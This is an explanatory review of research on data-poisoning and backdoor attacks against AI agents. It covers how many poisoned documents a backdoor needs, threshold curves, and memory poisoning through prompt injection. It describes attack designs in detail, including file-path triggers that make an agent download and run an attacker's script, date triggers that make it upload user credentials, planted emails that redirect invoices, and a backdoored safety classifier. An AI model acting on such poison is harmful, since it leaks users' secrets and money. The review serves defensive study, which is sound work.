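# How attacker skill and resources affect the success of data-poisoning attacks on AI agents

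## What does it mean to poison an AI agent, and how is an attacker's strength measured?

A data-poisoning attack on an AI agent plants harmful material in something the agent learns from, looks up or remembers, so that the agent later does what the attacker wants. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. Poisoning is older than language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generates signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Poisoning an agent can do more damage than making a spam filter misfile mail, because an agent can run programs on its user's computer.

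Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, built a backdoored agent. They trained a small language model on web text mixed with poisoned documents, then used clean data to turn it into a command-line agent. The agent handled ordinary requests normally, but when a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name, it often issued a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. In this scenario, the attacker does nothing after posting the documents, except perhaps change the script, because the user supplies the path in the course of ordinary work.

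A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular cue appears. The cue (here, the file path) is the trigger, and the action the attacker wants (the download command) is the payload. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, as each study defines success. Hu and colleagues mostly report a generous version, Pass@32, which counts a test prompt as a success if at least one of the agent's 32 attempts contains the payload. They use it because a deployed agent meets the trigger repeatedly and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The number of attempts greatly affects the result. If an agent produced the payload on 5% of attempts, independently each time, its Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

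### Where poison gets in

Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to that text. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant or agent by showing it examples of good answers, training it on people's preferences between answers, and rewarding it for completing tasks. Post-training uses less data, and developers usually guard that data more closely, though some of it comes from large numbers of outside contributors.

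A running agent is a loop in which a program sends the model a prompt, carries out any tool call in the model's output and puts the result into the next prompt. Many agents also search a retrieval store, a collection of documents they consult while working. Some have persistent memory, notes they save in one session and read in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agents saving a note when some text instructs them to, when their standing instructions are to keep anything relevant, or when a session has grown too long and they condense it.

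An attacker may try to poison the pretraining text, the post-training examples and ratings, the retrieval store, or anything the agent reads while working and might save. An attacker can also bypass all of these by training a malicious model and publishing it for others to download. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attacker.

Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" only for attacks on training data, while people who work on agents commonly apply "poisoning" to memory and retrieval stores as well. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" only when the victim does the training, and "model poisoning" when the attacker interferes with the training procedure and gives the victim the resulting model. They also found that researchers use "stealthiness" both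 for poison that is hard to detect and for poison that is small in quantity, which are different advantages for an attacker.

### Poisoning and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. Models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a model may follow instructions in text that the user only wanted it to summarise. An ordinary injection lasts only as long as the session, while poison stays in the data or the memory. Dash and colleagues describe this as a difference in effort, because an injection has to be in front of the model each time, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write.

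Prompt injection and poisoning overlap when an agent can save what it reads. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers outgoing invoices to go to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email is no longer in its context. The prompt injection has then poisoned the agent's memory. The user may not notice anything wrong. In a similar example in *MemHarmBench* (2026), the agent writes the expense summary the user asked for, but with the wrong recipient in it.

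*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the overlap between prompt injection and poisoning by separating how an injection arrives from how long it lasts. An injection can come from what a user types or from outside content, and in either case its influence can end with the session or outlast it. Poisoning a retrieval store is another borderline case. Vassilev and colleagues list it under indirect prompt injection because the planted document has its effect only when the model reads it. But the document also stays in the store until somebody removes it, which is a good reason to count it as poison. A backdoor from training may also depend on an injection. If the trigger is a rare string that no user would type, the attacker has to plant that string somewhere the agent will read it.

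In tests by Yang and colleagues, planted text worked less often on later tasks than in the session when the agent first read it. With A-MEM, one of the five memory systems they compared, it worked in 25% of those first sessions and on 21% of later tasks. But there were many later tasks, and the attack succeeded on at least one of them in 46% of runs.

### Six kinds of attacker strength

"A capable attacker" can mean someone with good access, a lot of poison, knowledge of the target, skill at writing poison, repeated attempts to learn from, or money and staff. In practice, an attacker can have some of these without the others.

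Access means what the attacker can control or query. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data, control of resources that the model will read, control of the model itself, and the ability to send it queries. Studies tend to assume the attacker has the access they need. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, object that researchers seldom justify this assumption, even though developers filter web text heavily and keep much of their training data private. A backdoor attacker ordinarily needs to influence both the training data and the later input, but the file-path backdoor requires influence over only the training data, because its trigger is an ordinary path that the victim provides.

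The amount of poison can be measured by the poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples or documents, or by the poison rate, which is their share of all the data. A thousand poisoned documents in a collection of a million make a poison rate of 0.1%. If the developer then doubles the clean data (the data the attacker did not touch), the rate falls by about half but the count stays the same.

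An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box (the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings) through gray-box to black-box (the attacker knows almost none of this). Vassilev and colleagues rightly classify knowledge separately from access, since an attacker can know every parameter of a published model but be unable to change what its developer trains on next.

Craft is how well the attacker writes the poison. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing it, both at a poison rate of 0.1%. On their largest model, documents that stated the link between trigger and payload in ordinary prose reached a Pass@32 of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for fake transcripts of an agent misbehaving.

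An attacker who can test a poison and see the results can improve it. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text over several rounds, testing each version in a practice environment. The share of later tasks that ended as the attacker wanted rose from 15% to 46% with the memory system Letta, but only from 8% to 9% with Graphiti. The model also received a description of each memory system, so some of the gain may come from that knowledge rather than from feedback.

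Attackers use money and staff mostly to gain the other five. For instance, an attacker can gain access to a published dataset by buying lapsed web domains from which it still draws pages.

The attackers in these experiments do not fit on a single scale of capability. Security analysts often use such a scale, which is useful for planning. The research organisation RAND, for example, ranks attackers by operational capacity in five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states.

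| Study | Access | Amount | Knowledge | Feedback | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Web text that enters pretraining | Up to 0.1% of the text, about 500,000 documents | Nothing about the model, its training or its deployment | None | At least one of 32 attempts contains the payload |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | All of the training; the attacker publishes the model | 25 to 3,181 examples, varied on purpose | Complete for the model, none of the user's set-up | Free to test before release | A triggered conversation contains the malicious tool call |
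| Yang and colleagues | The result of one tool call | One passage | A description of the memory system | Several rounds of practice | The agent pursues the attacker's aim in a later task |
| Dash and colleagues | Pages, files and messages that the agent reads | One passage per test | Public documentation | Outside interaction only | The malicious instruction reaches memory |

Pallakonda and colleagues' attacker would rank first by access but near the bottom by skill. The poison is one fixed command added to copies of ordinary conversations, yet it works on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The amounts of poison in the table range from half a million documents to a single passage, but needing only one passage doesn't indicate a stronger attacker, because the passage goes into a different part of the system. Similarly, a state agency with a large budget but no access to a firm's private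 document store may do worse against that firm's agent than a supplier whose emails the agent reads every day.

### The chain every attack must complete

A poisoning attack must pass through the same steps whatever the attacker's skill and resources. First, the dataset, store or agent must accept the poison. Then the model must learn it, or the memory must store it. Learned poison must survive further training, while stored poison must come up in a later search. The trigger, or at least a suitable situation, must then occur, and the agent must act on the poison.

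Suppose an attacker sends a false notice about a supplier's bank details to 1,000 separate agents. Filters let 800 notices through, and 720 agents save what they read. The saved note comes up in a later session in 360 cases, and 216 of those sessions involve paying the supplier. In 54 of them, the agent pays the wrong account. The overall success rate is the product of the five stage rates, or 80% × 90% × 50% × 60% × 25% = 5.4%. Each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. The last stage has the lowest rate, so even if the other four were perfect, the attacker would succeed only 250 times. If every agent that received the notice saved it, successes would rise from 54 to 60, while doubling the final rate would raise them to 108.

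Xie and colleagues measured a shorter version of this chain on working agents. They multiplied three rates: how often agents wrote the poison to lasting storage, how often it re-entered a later session, and how often it then changed what the agent did. The step that failed most often differed between models. For GLM-5.1 on online-shopping tasks, the three rates were 37.0%, 93.3% and 100%, for an overall rate of 34.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B on travel tasks, they were 85.0%, 69.1% and 12.6%, for an overall rate of 7.5%. To improve on these results, an attacker would mainly need to get the poison stored more often in the first case and to make it change the agent's behavior more often in the second.

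Other experiments find the same gap between storing and acting. In the tests by Yang and colleagues before any rewriting, four of the five memory systems stored some form of the poison nearly every time, yet only about a quarter of retrievals led to the behaviour the attacker wanted. Leong (2026) tested 29 commercially hosted models in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* and also treats storing and acting as separate events. In those tests, whether GPT-5.4 leaked anything depended on the later request. It leaked nothing in 40 runs when asked to draft an email, but leaked in all 20 runs when given the text and asked to send it.

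An "attack success rate" (ASR) that covers only one stage of an attack can mislead a hasty reader. Dash and colleagues use ASR for the share of cases in which the malicious instruction reached memory, and report separately how often a stored instruction influenced a later session. Their ASR averages 34% for the agent OpenClaw and 67% for the agent HERMES, about twice as high. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack, and then averaging, gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. This combined rate, which is the one a user would care about, is roughly eight times as high for HERMES.

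### Two shapes of curve

A single planted note either passes or fails each stage. With poisoned training data, the chance that the model learns the backdoor depends on how many poisoned documents get through the filter. A graph of attack success against the amount of poison, or against any other attacker resource, is called a dose-response curve.

On a hypothetical gradual curve, attack success rises steadily with the number of poisoned examples, so 200 give 20% and 400 give 40%. On a hypothetical threshold curve, success stays near zero up to 750 examples, then rises sharply to near its maximum by 1,000. That narrow range is the threshold. A filter that removes half the poison always lowers success on the gradual curve, where an attacker with 400 examples drops from 40% to 20%. On the threshold curve, the same filter cuts success from near its maximum to near zero for an attacker with 1,000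 examples, but makes almost no difference to one with 4,000. Its value there depends on how much poison the attacker can place, which the defender usually has to guess.

The shape of the curve also affects what a defender can learn from a test. If the curve is gradual, a trial with a small dose gives at least a hint of what a larger dose would do, but near a threshold it gives none. When Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples, no model trained on fewer than 750 acquired the backdoor (defined as at least 90% ASR), but from about 1,000 it became common. A developer who stopped testing at 700 examples would have concluded that the training recipe was safe.

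## How much poisoned training data is needed, and do bigger models or datasets raise the amount?

Researchers used to assume that someone who poisons pretraining data controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. Developers commonly use about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (a number that training adjusts). A model with 600 million parameters would then be trained on 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion. If a poisoned document has about 1,700 tokens, a 0.1% share is roughly 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 150,000 for the larger one.

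Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as the dataset grew, so their share of the data shrank. The number needed for a successful attack hardly changed.

### The 250-document result

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

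Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a payload of gibberish made from random tokens. The attack is crude, but researchers can measure it in a model that has only been pretrained. At that stage, they can't measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable each token is) on 300 test prompts, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Models of all four sizes acquired the backdoor when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

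Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, but they are also trained on more clean data, which might dilute the poison. In a comparison across model sizes, these two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and double the text help separate them by varying the clean data while keeping the model the same size. Curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, show the 600-million-parameter model starting to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text. So dilution itself seems weak for this payload. The 7-billion and 13-billion models started a little earlier, after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

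Souly and colleagues then tried a second payload, which made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, using poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered outputs that changed language. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASRs, regardless of the poison rate.

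The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when they made up a large part of a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, so fifty poisoned examples in one batch have less effect than fifty spread over many. This should matter little for poison on the web, which would end up scattered across batches anyway.

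### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests containing the trigger and refuse other harmful requests. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered harmful requests that the model complied with. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples.

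OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when given the language-switching backdoor. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

They also looked for a formula that fitted the results. For Llama, with *k* poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, it was

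ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, while dataset size matters only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the logarithm by two-thirds, which an attacker can offset with three to four more poisoned examples. The required number of poisoned examples therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of dataset size, so it barely grows. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor guide to datasets far outside the range they tested.

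The number of poisoned examples needed depended more on how the developer trained the model than on the amount of clean data. In runs with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate (how much the model changes at each update) to a sixteenth raised the number needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90.

Clean data also lowers ASR much more when it comes after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed. Souly and colleagues trained Llama on all the poisoned examples first, and a long run of clean examples afterwards cut ASR to nearly zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the ASR of the language-switching backdoor to below 30%. Those examples directly opposed the payload, though, and a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write.

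### Does the count hold for agents?

Souly and colleagues did not test agent actions, models as large as those leading companies deploy, or whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

Later work on agents also found that the number of poisoned examples matters, but in one study 250 were not enough. When Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned agents to make a malicious tool call, the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, determined whether the backdoor took hold. Hu and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, with the download command as the payload, and then ran a full round of clean post-training. Models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters all had a Pass@32 of 0%.

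Results were erratic at larger fixed counts of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither count nor rate explains that order. Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs in this project varied widely. At a poison rate of 0.1%, for example, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the same trigger ended between 3.8% and 20.0%.

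Hu and colleagues tested the file-path trigger, which worked far better, on the largest model with only 250 and about 500,000 documents. The number an attacker would need could be anywhere between the two. Why 250 was too few is also unclear, because this experiment differs from the gibberish one in both the payload and the post-training.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data never helped the attacker in these experiments, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which it did.

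A model can pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it, provided the data came from a model with the same starting point. This is called subliminal learning. One experiment used it to poison Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers told the model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned data contained no German. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists. The clean data was lists that the ordinary Qwen3-8B had written for users with other names or no name.

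When Clarke and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, it never answered in German. As they added clean lists to the same 5,000, it answered in German more often when an ordinary chat question included the name. It did so 72% of the time with 100,000 clean lists, even though the poison rate had fallen from 100% to about 5%. When the question didn't include the name, the model kept answering in English.

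More clean data also means more training steps, so one experiment tested whether the extra steps explained the result. Training on the poison alone for as many steps still gave 0%. Using 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones gave at most 4%.

They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poison rate. German replies rose from 0% with no poison to a peak of 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of it was. A second set of runs showed a similar rise and fall, but German replies reached only 36.7% at the 30% poison rate and peaked at the 35% rate, so the exact position of the peak is unreliable.

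The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book. With 600 of these, Qwen3-8B wrote like someone from that century in 8.1% of its replies to the trigger. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%. A language model judged the replies, and Clarke and colleagues found it lenient. They checked a sample of its positive verdicts for another model by hand and agreed with only about 56%. Even after a large correction for this, the increase would still be clear, and a small image classifier showed the same pattern without such a judge.

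### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so the data doesn't show which one goes with German. Suppose the task contributes *u* to the tendency to answer in German and the name contributes *v*.

1. Each poisoned example contains both the task and the name, and training on it pushes *u* + *v* towards 1. Any split between the two fits equally well.
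2. Training also favours small changes to the original model. The task shapes the whole prompt and reply while the name is a single word, so attaching German to the task takes a smaller change. The model therefore puts nearly everything into *u*.
3. An ordinary chat question with the name in it contains no number task. Only *v* counts there, and *v* is close to zero, so the model answers in English.
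4. Each clean example contains the task without the name and without the trait, which pushes *u* towards 0. To keep fitting the poisoned examples, the model has to raise *v*. The name alone is then enough to produce German.

The preference for small changes works like a set of extra examples without the trait: *a* of them contain only the task and *c* contain only the name, with *a* much smaller than *c*. With *P* poisoned and *N* clean examples, training then minimises

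*P*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*a* + *N*)*u*² + *cv*²

and the solution for the name's contribution is

*v* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *N*))

As an illustration, Clarke and colleagues set *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *v* is about 0.03. It stays at about 0.03 with 100,000 poisoned examples, because the term *c*/*a* dominates. But adding 100,000 clean examples to the original 5,000 poisoned ones raises *v* to 0.76. The full version of the formula also discounts clean examples that don't resemble the poisoned task. This fits their finding that German replies fell to 0% when general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists.

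The regression fits less well at the extremes. For 400 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples it predicts about 0.21, but in the experiment 400 produced no German replies and 500 produced 18%. It also doesn't account for Gemma-3-4b, a Google model, learning the backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 or more poisoned lists, or for cases in which too much clean data weakens the poison. With 500 poisoned lists, the better of two runs fell from 24% with 25,000 clean lists to 2% with 200,000, by which point most batches contained no poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked even with 400,000 clean ones.

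Souly and colleagues saw no such strengthening, probably because their data always contained contrasting examples without the trigger. For every harmful request with the trigger, their Llama dataset had a harmful request without it, followed by a refusal. In pretraining, all the ordinary text provides the contrast.

Whether clean data strengthens an attack also depends on the payload. In the gibberish attack, the poisoned documents directly show the model gibberish after the trigger, whereas Clarke and colleagues tested whether a trait would spread from number lists to conversation. In their image classifier, the trigger nearly always worked on the kinds of digit they had poisoned, with or without clean data. On other digits, clean data raised its success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%. The added risk from clean data therefore applies mainly to behaviour that has to carry over from the poisoned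 task to new ones.

A developer who vets a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a test model on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by training on the batch mixed with similar clean examples. An attacker who knows roughly what the developer's other data looks like could rely on this.

### Do larger models learn poison more readily?

Earlier work suggested that they do. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from 2023 and 2024, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned. Because neither the number nor the percentage of poisoned examples depended on the model, the study isolates the effect of model size better than one in which the dataset grows with the model.

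Bowen and colleagues tested three kinds of poison. One taught the model to answer harmful requests, one taught it a hostile view of a politician, and one was a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. They scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose after fine-tuning. Scores rose more in larger models for harmful answers (*p* = 0.001) and political bias (*p* = 0.022). The code backdoor, which is the closest of the three to an attack on an agent, showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.129).

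In one model family, Google's Gemma-2, larger versions learned less from the poisoned data, against the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues report results with and without this family. The code backdoor result also becomes statistically significant without it, but excluding the only family that goes against the trend is a poor way to reach significance. They couldn't tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one was unusually easy to poison.

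Results from 2026 conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable, even within one project. When Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text and poisoned 0.1% of it, their agent backdoors grew stronger with model size. But in their runs with 50,000 documents, the backdoor was far weaker in the largest model than in the middle one. The largest model also had the most clean data in those runs, and each size had only one run, so this is weak evidence against the trend. These results give defenders no good reason to assume that a larger model is safer.

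### What "near-constant" covers

For a given payload and training method, adding clean data barely changes the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. That number varies between attacks, as the counts so far show.

| Study | Payload | Stage poisoned | Too few | Enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Replies in German | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Below about 50 | 50 to 90, for an ASR above 80% |
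| Clarke and colleagues | Replies in German, learned from number lists | Fine-tuning, with 100,000 clean examples | 400 | 500 for 18% German replies, 5,000 for 72% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Malicious tool call | Fine-tuning | Below 750 | Often about 1,000, for an ASR of at least 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Download command | Pretraining, then clean post-training | 250 | About 500,000, for a Pass@32 of 92.7% in the largest model |

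The studies define success differently, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, but the differences between payloads and training methods are far larger than any effect of dataset size that Souly and colleagues measured. A developer therefore can't use an experiment with gibberish to estimate how much poison their own agent could withstand.

The counts also include only documents that reach the training data, so an attacker may have to post many more. Counting documents is imprecise too, because their length can vary. Anthropic points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the dataset could make that page longer.

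The pattern applies to backdoors but not to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law in the poison rate, so each doubling of the rate multiplied the damage by about the same factor. Larger models were more sensitive. The rate probably matters here because clean and corrupted text train the same predictions, whereas clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to remove the backdoor. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything still has to increase the amount of poisoned text in proportion to the size of the dataset.

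## Does success rise gradually with the amount of poison, or jump at a threshold?

In several experiments on language models, attack success climbs from near zero to near its maximum as the amount of poison grows two- to fivefold. The climb looks like a jump if an experiment tests only widely spaced amounts, and more like a slope if the amounts are closer together. Chance also has a large effect within that range, so two training runs on the same data can produce one backdoor that nearly always works and one that usually fails.

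### 161 training runs on one agent

The most detailed evidence for agents comes from Pallakonda and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. The training data were software-engineering conversations in which an assistant runs shell commands. Each conversation had a clean and a poisoned copy. The poisoned copy differed only in having a later date at the top and an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials, so the date served as the trigger.

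They independently varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. Where outcomes began to change, they trained four models on each combination, differing only in random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of 1,000 triggered conversations in which the model issued the malicious command. They counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%.

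By that rule, 63 of the 161 runs installed the backdoor. All of them used at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data mattered much less. Runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed even when poison made up nearly half of the data, while 22 of the 48 runs with a poisoned share of 25% to 35% succeeded.

Pallakonda and colleagues go further and say that grouping the runs by share gives no steady trend, but their figures don't quite support this. Installations rose from 0 of 18 runs where poison was under 15% of the data to 4 of 4 where it was over 65%, and the only dip in between, to 6 of 17, is small enough to be chance. Some trend is likely even if only the number of poisoned examples matters, because adding them to a fixed clean set raises both their number and their share. A more serious doubt is that every model trained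 for two passes through its data, so a larger clean set brought more updates, which may have offset some of the dilution.

### Whether it installs, and how strongly

Success can depend heavily on luck. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, well above the minimum, the four models reached ASRs of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, even though they had trained on the same examples. Their final training losses, the measure of error that a developer would watch, were within 0.007 of each other, so the developer could not have told from the training record which models had learned the backdoor.

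Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor installs but does not affect its strength once installed. On this view, adding poison makes a training run more likely to learn the backdoor, and any backdoor that is learned will fire almost every time it is triggered.

The conclusion follows partly from the definition. If "installed" means an ASR of at least 90%, installed backdoors can't differ by more than ten percentage points. The runs at 88.6% and 23.1% both count as failures, but the first backdoor would activate on nearly nine in ten triggered requests, and the second would still upload the user's credentials on almost a quarter of them. A safer interpretation is that, near the transition, chance affects a backdoor's strength more than a modest change in the amount of poison does.

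The researchers rightly don't estimate the probability of installation for any single combination, because two successes in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The number of successes didn't rise steadily as they added poison. They checked the data files and training runs for mistakes, found none, and attributed the unevenness to the random seeds.

### When the poison outnumbers the clean data

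The same runs showed a second limit, which does depend on proportions. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how often each model issued the malicious command in 1,000 conversations without a trigger, and counted a backdoor as quiet if the model did so in at most 2% of them.

| Clean examples | Backdoors installed | Of these, quiet without the trigger | Median rate of firing without the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
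| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors stayed inactive without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. This is probably because a model can fit a mostly poisoned dataset fairly well by always issuing the command, and it needs enough clean conversations to learn when not to issue it. Clarke and colleagues give a similar explanation for their finding that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, since their clean examples also taught the model which cue mattered.

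An attacker who builds the whole training set therefore needs about a thousand poisoned examples or more, and at least as many clean ones. If too few clean examples make the model show the poisoned behavior on every input, it is easy to catch. These requirements hardly constrain an attacker who slips poison into a developer's large dataset, because the developer supplies all the clean data needed.

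### A jump that became a slope

A smaller experiment shows how easily a threshold can appear and then disappear. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a classifier that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless requests. The classifier isn't an agent, but developers use such classifiers to screen input to their applications, so a backdoor in one lets attacks through.

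Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The clean set had 546 examples. Each poisoned example was an attack prompt with a trigger phrase in front and the label "harmless". The attack success rate (ASR) was the share of 60 test attacks that the classifier labeled harmless when the trigger phrase came before them.

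In a first sweep, with one run at each count, the attack success rate was at most 1.7% (one attack in 60) with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and 100% with 25 and 50. Single runs at such widely spaced counts can't distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise with a lot of random variation, so Lelle then trained three adapters at every count from 15 to 24.

| Poisoned examples | Mean ASR of three runs | Standard deviation |
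| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 16 | 30.6% | 6.8 |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 |
| 18 | 45.6% | 13.9 |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 |
| 21 | 78.9% | 15.5 |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 |

A mean of 31% could come from runs that all work about a third of the time, or from some runs that always work and others that never do. The second case would give a standard deviation of nearly 50 points. The actual standard deviation at 15 examples is 8.6 points, so each of those adapters had learned a partial backdoor. Even at 22 examples, where the runs differed most, the standard deviation is less than half of what all-or-nothing runs would produce.

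The finer sweep doesn't cover the bottom of the curve. The attack success rate was already 31% at 15 examples, and the only result at 10 is from a single run, so the initial rise could still be abrupt.

Lelle attributes the wide spread between 18 and 22 to the choice of examples, theorizing that some attack prompts are more effective as poison than others. That may be true, but each seed also changed the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. In the Qwen3-4B runs, every seed used the same examples and the outcomes still ranged from 23.1% to 99.7%, so the choice of examples can't be the whole explanation.

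More poison also widened the set of phrases that worked. The trigger was a citation of a technical standard. With 20 poisoned examples, 53% of the test attacks succeeded when they used the exact phrase, and 26% succeeded when they cited other standards in the same series. With 25, the figures were 100% and 92%. These results come from one adapter at each count, but they suggest that a backdoor can still be changing after its success on the original trigger has levelled off.

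### What moves the curve

Lelle found that the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model took fewer poisoned examples to compromise. Mean ASR over three runs was 6% with 3 poisoned examples, 26% with 5, 66% with 7, 85% with 10 and 96% with 15. The paper's summary gives 58% at 5 examples, but that was the highest of the three runs, and the other two reached 3% and 15%. The smaller model needed 23 examples to pass 90%. This difference fits Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models usually learned more from the same poison.

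The larger model's curve is no steeper, though. In the smaller model, the attack's success rate rose from almost nothing to 92% when the number of poisoned examples went from 10 to 23, a little more than double. The same rise in the larger model took a fivefold increase, from 3 examples to 15.

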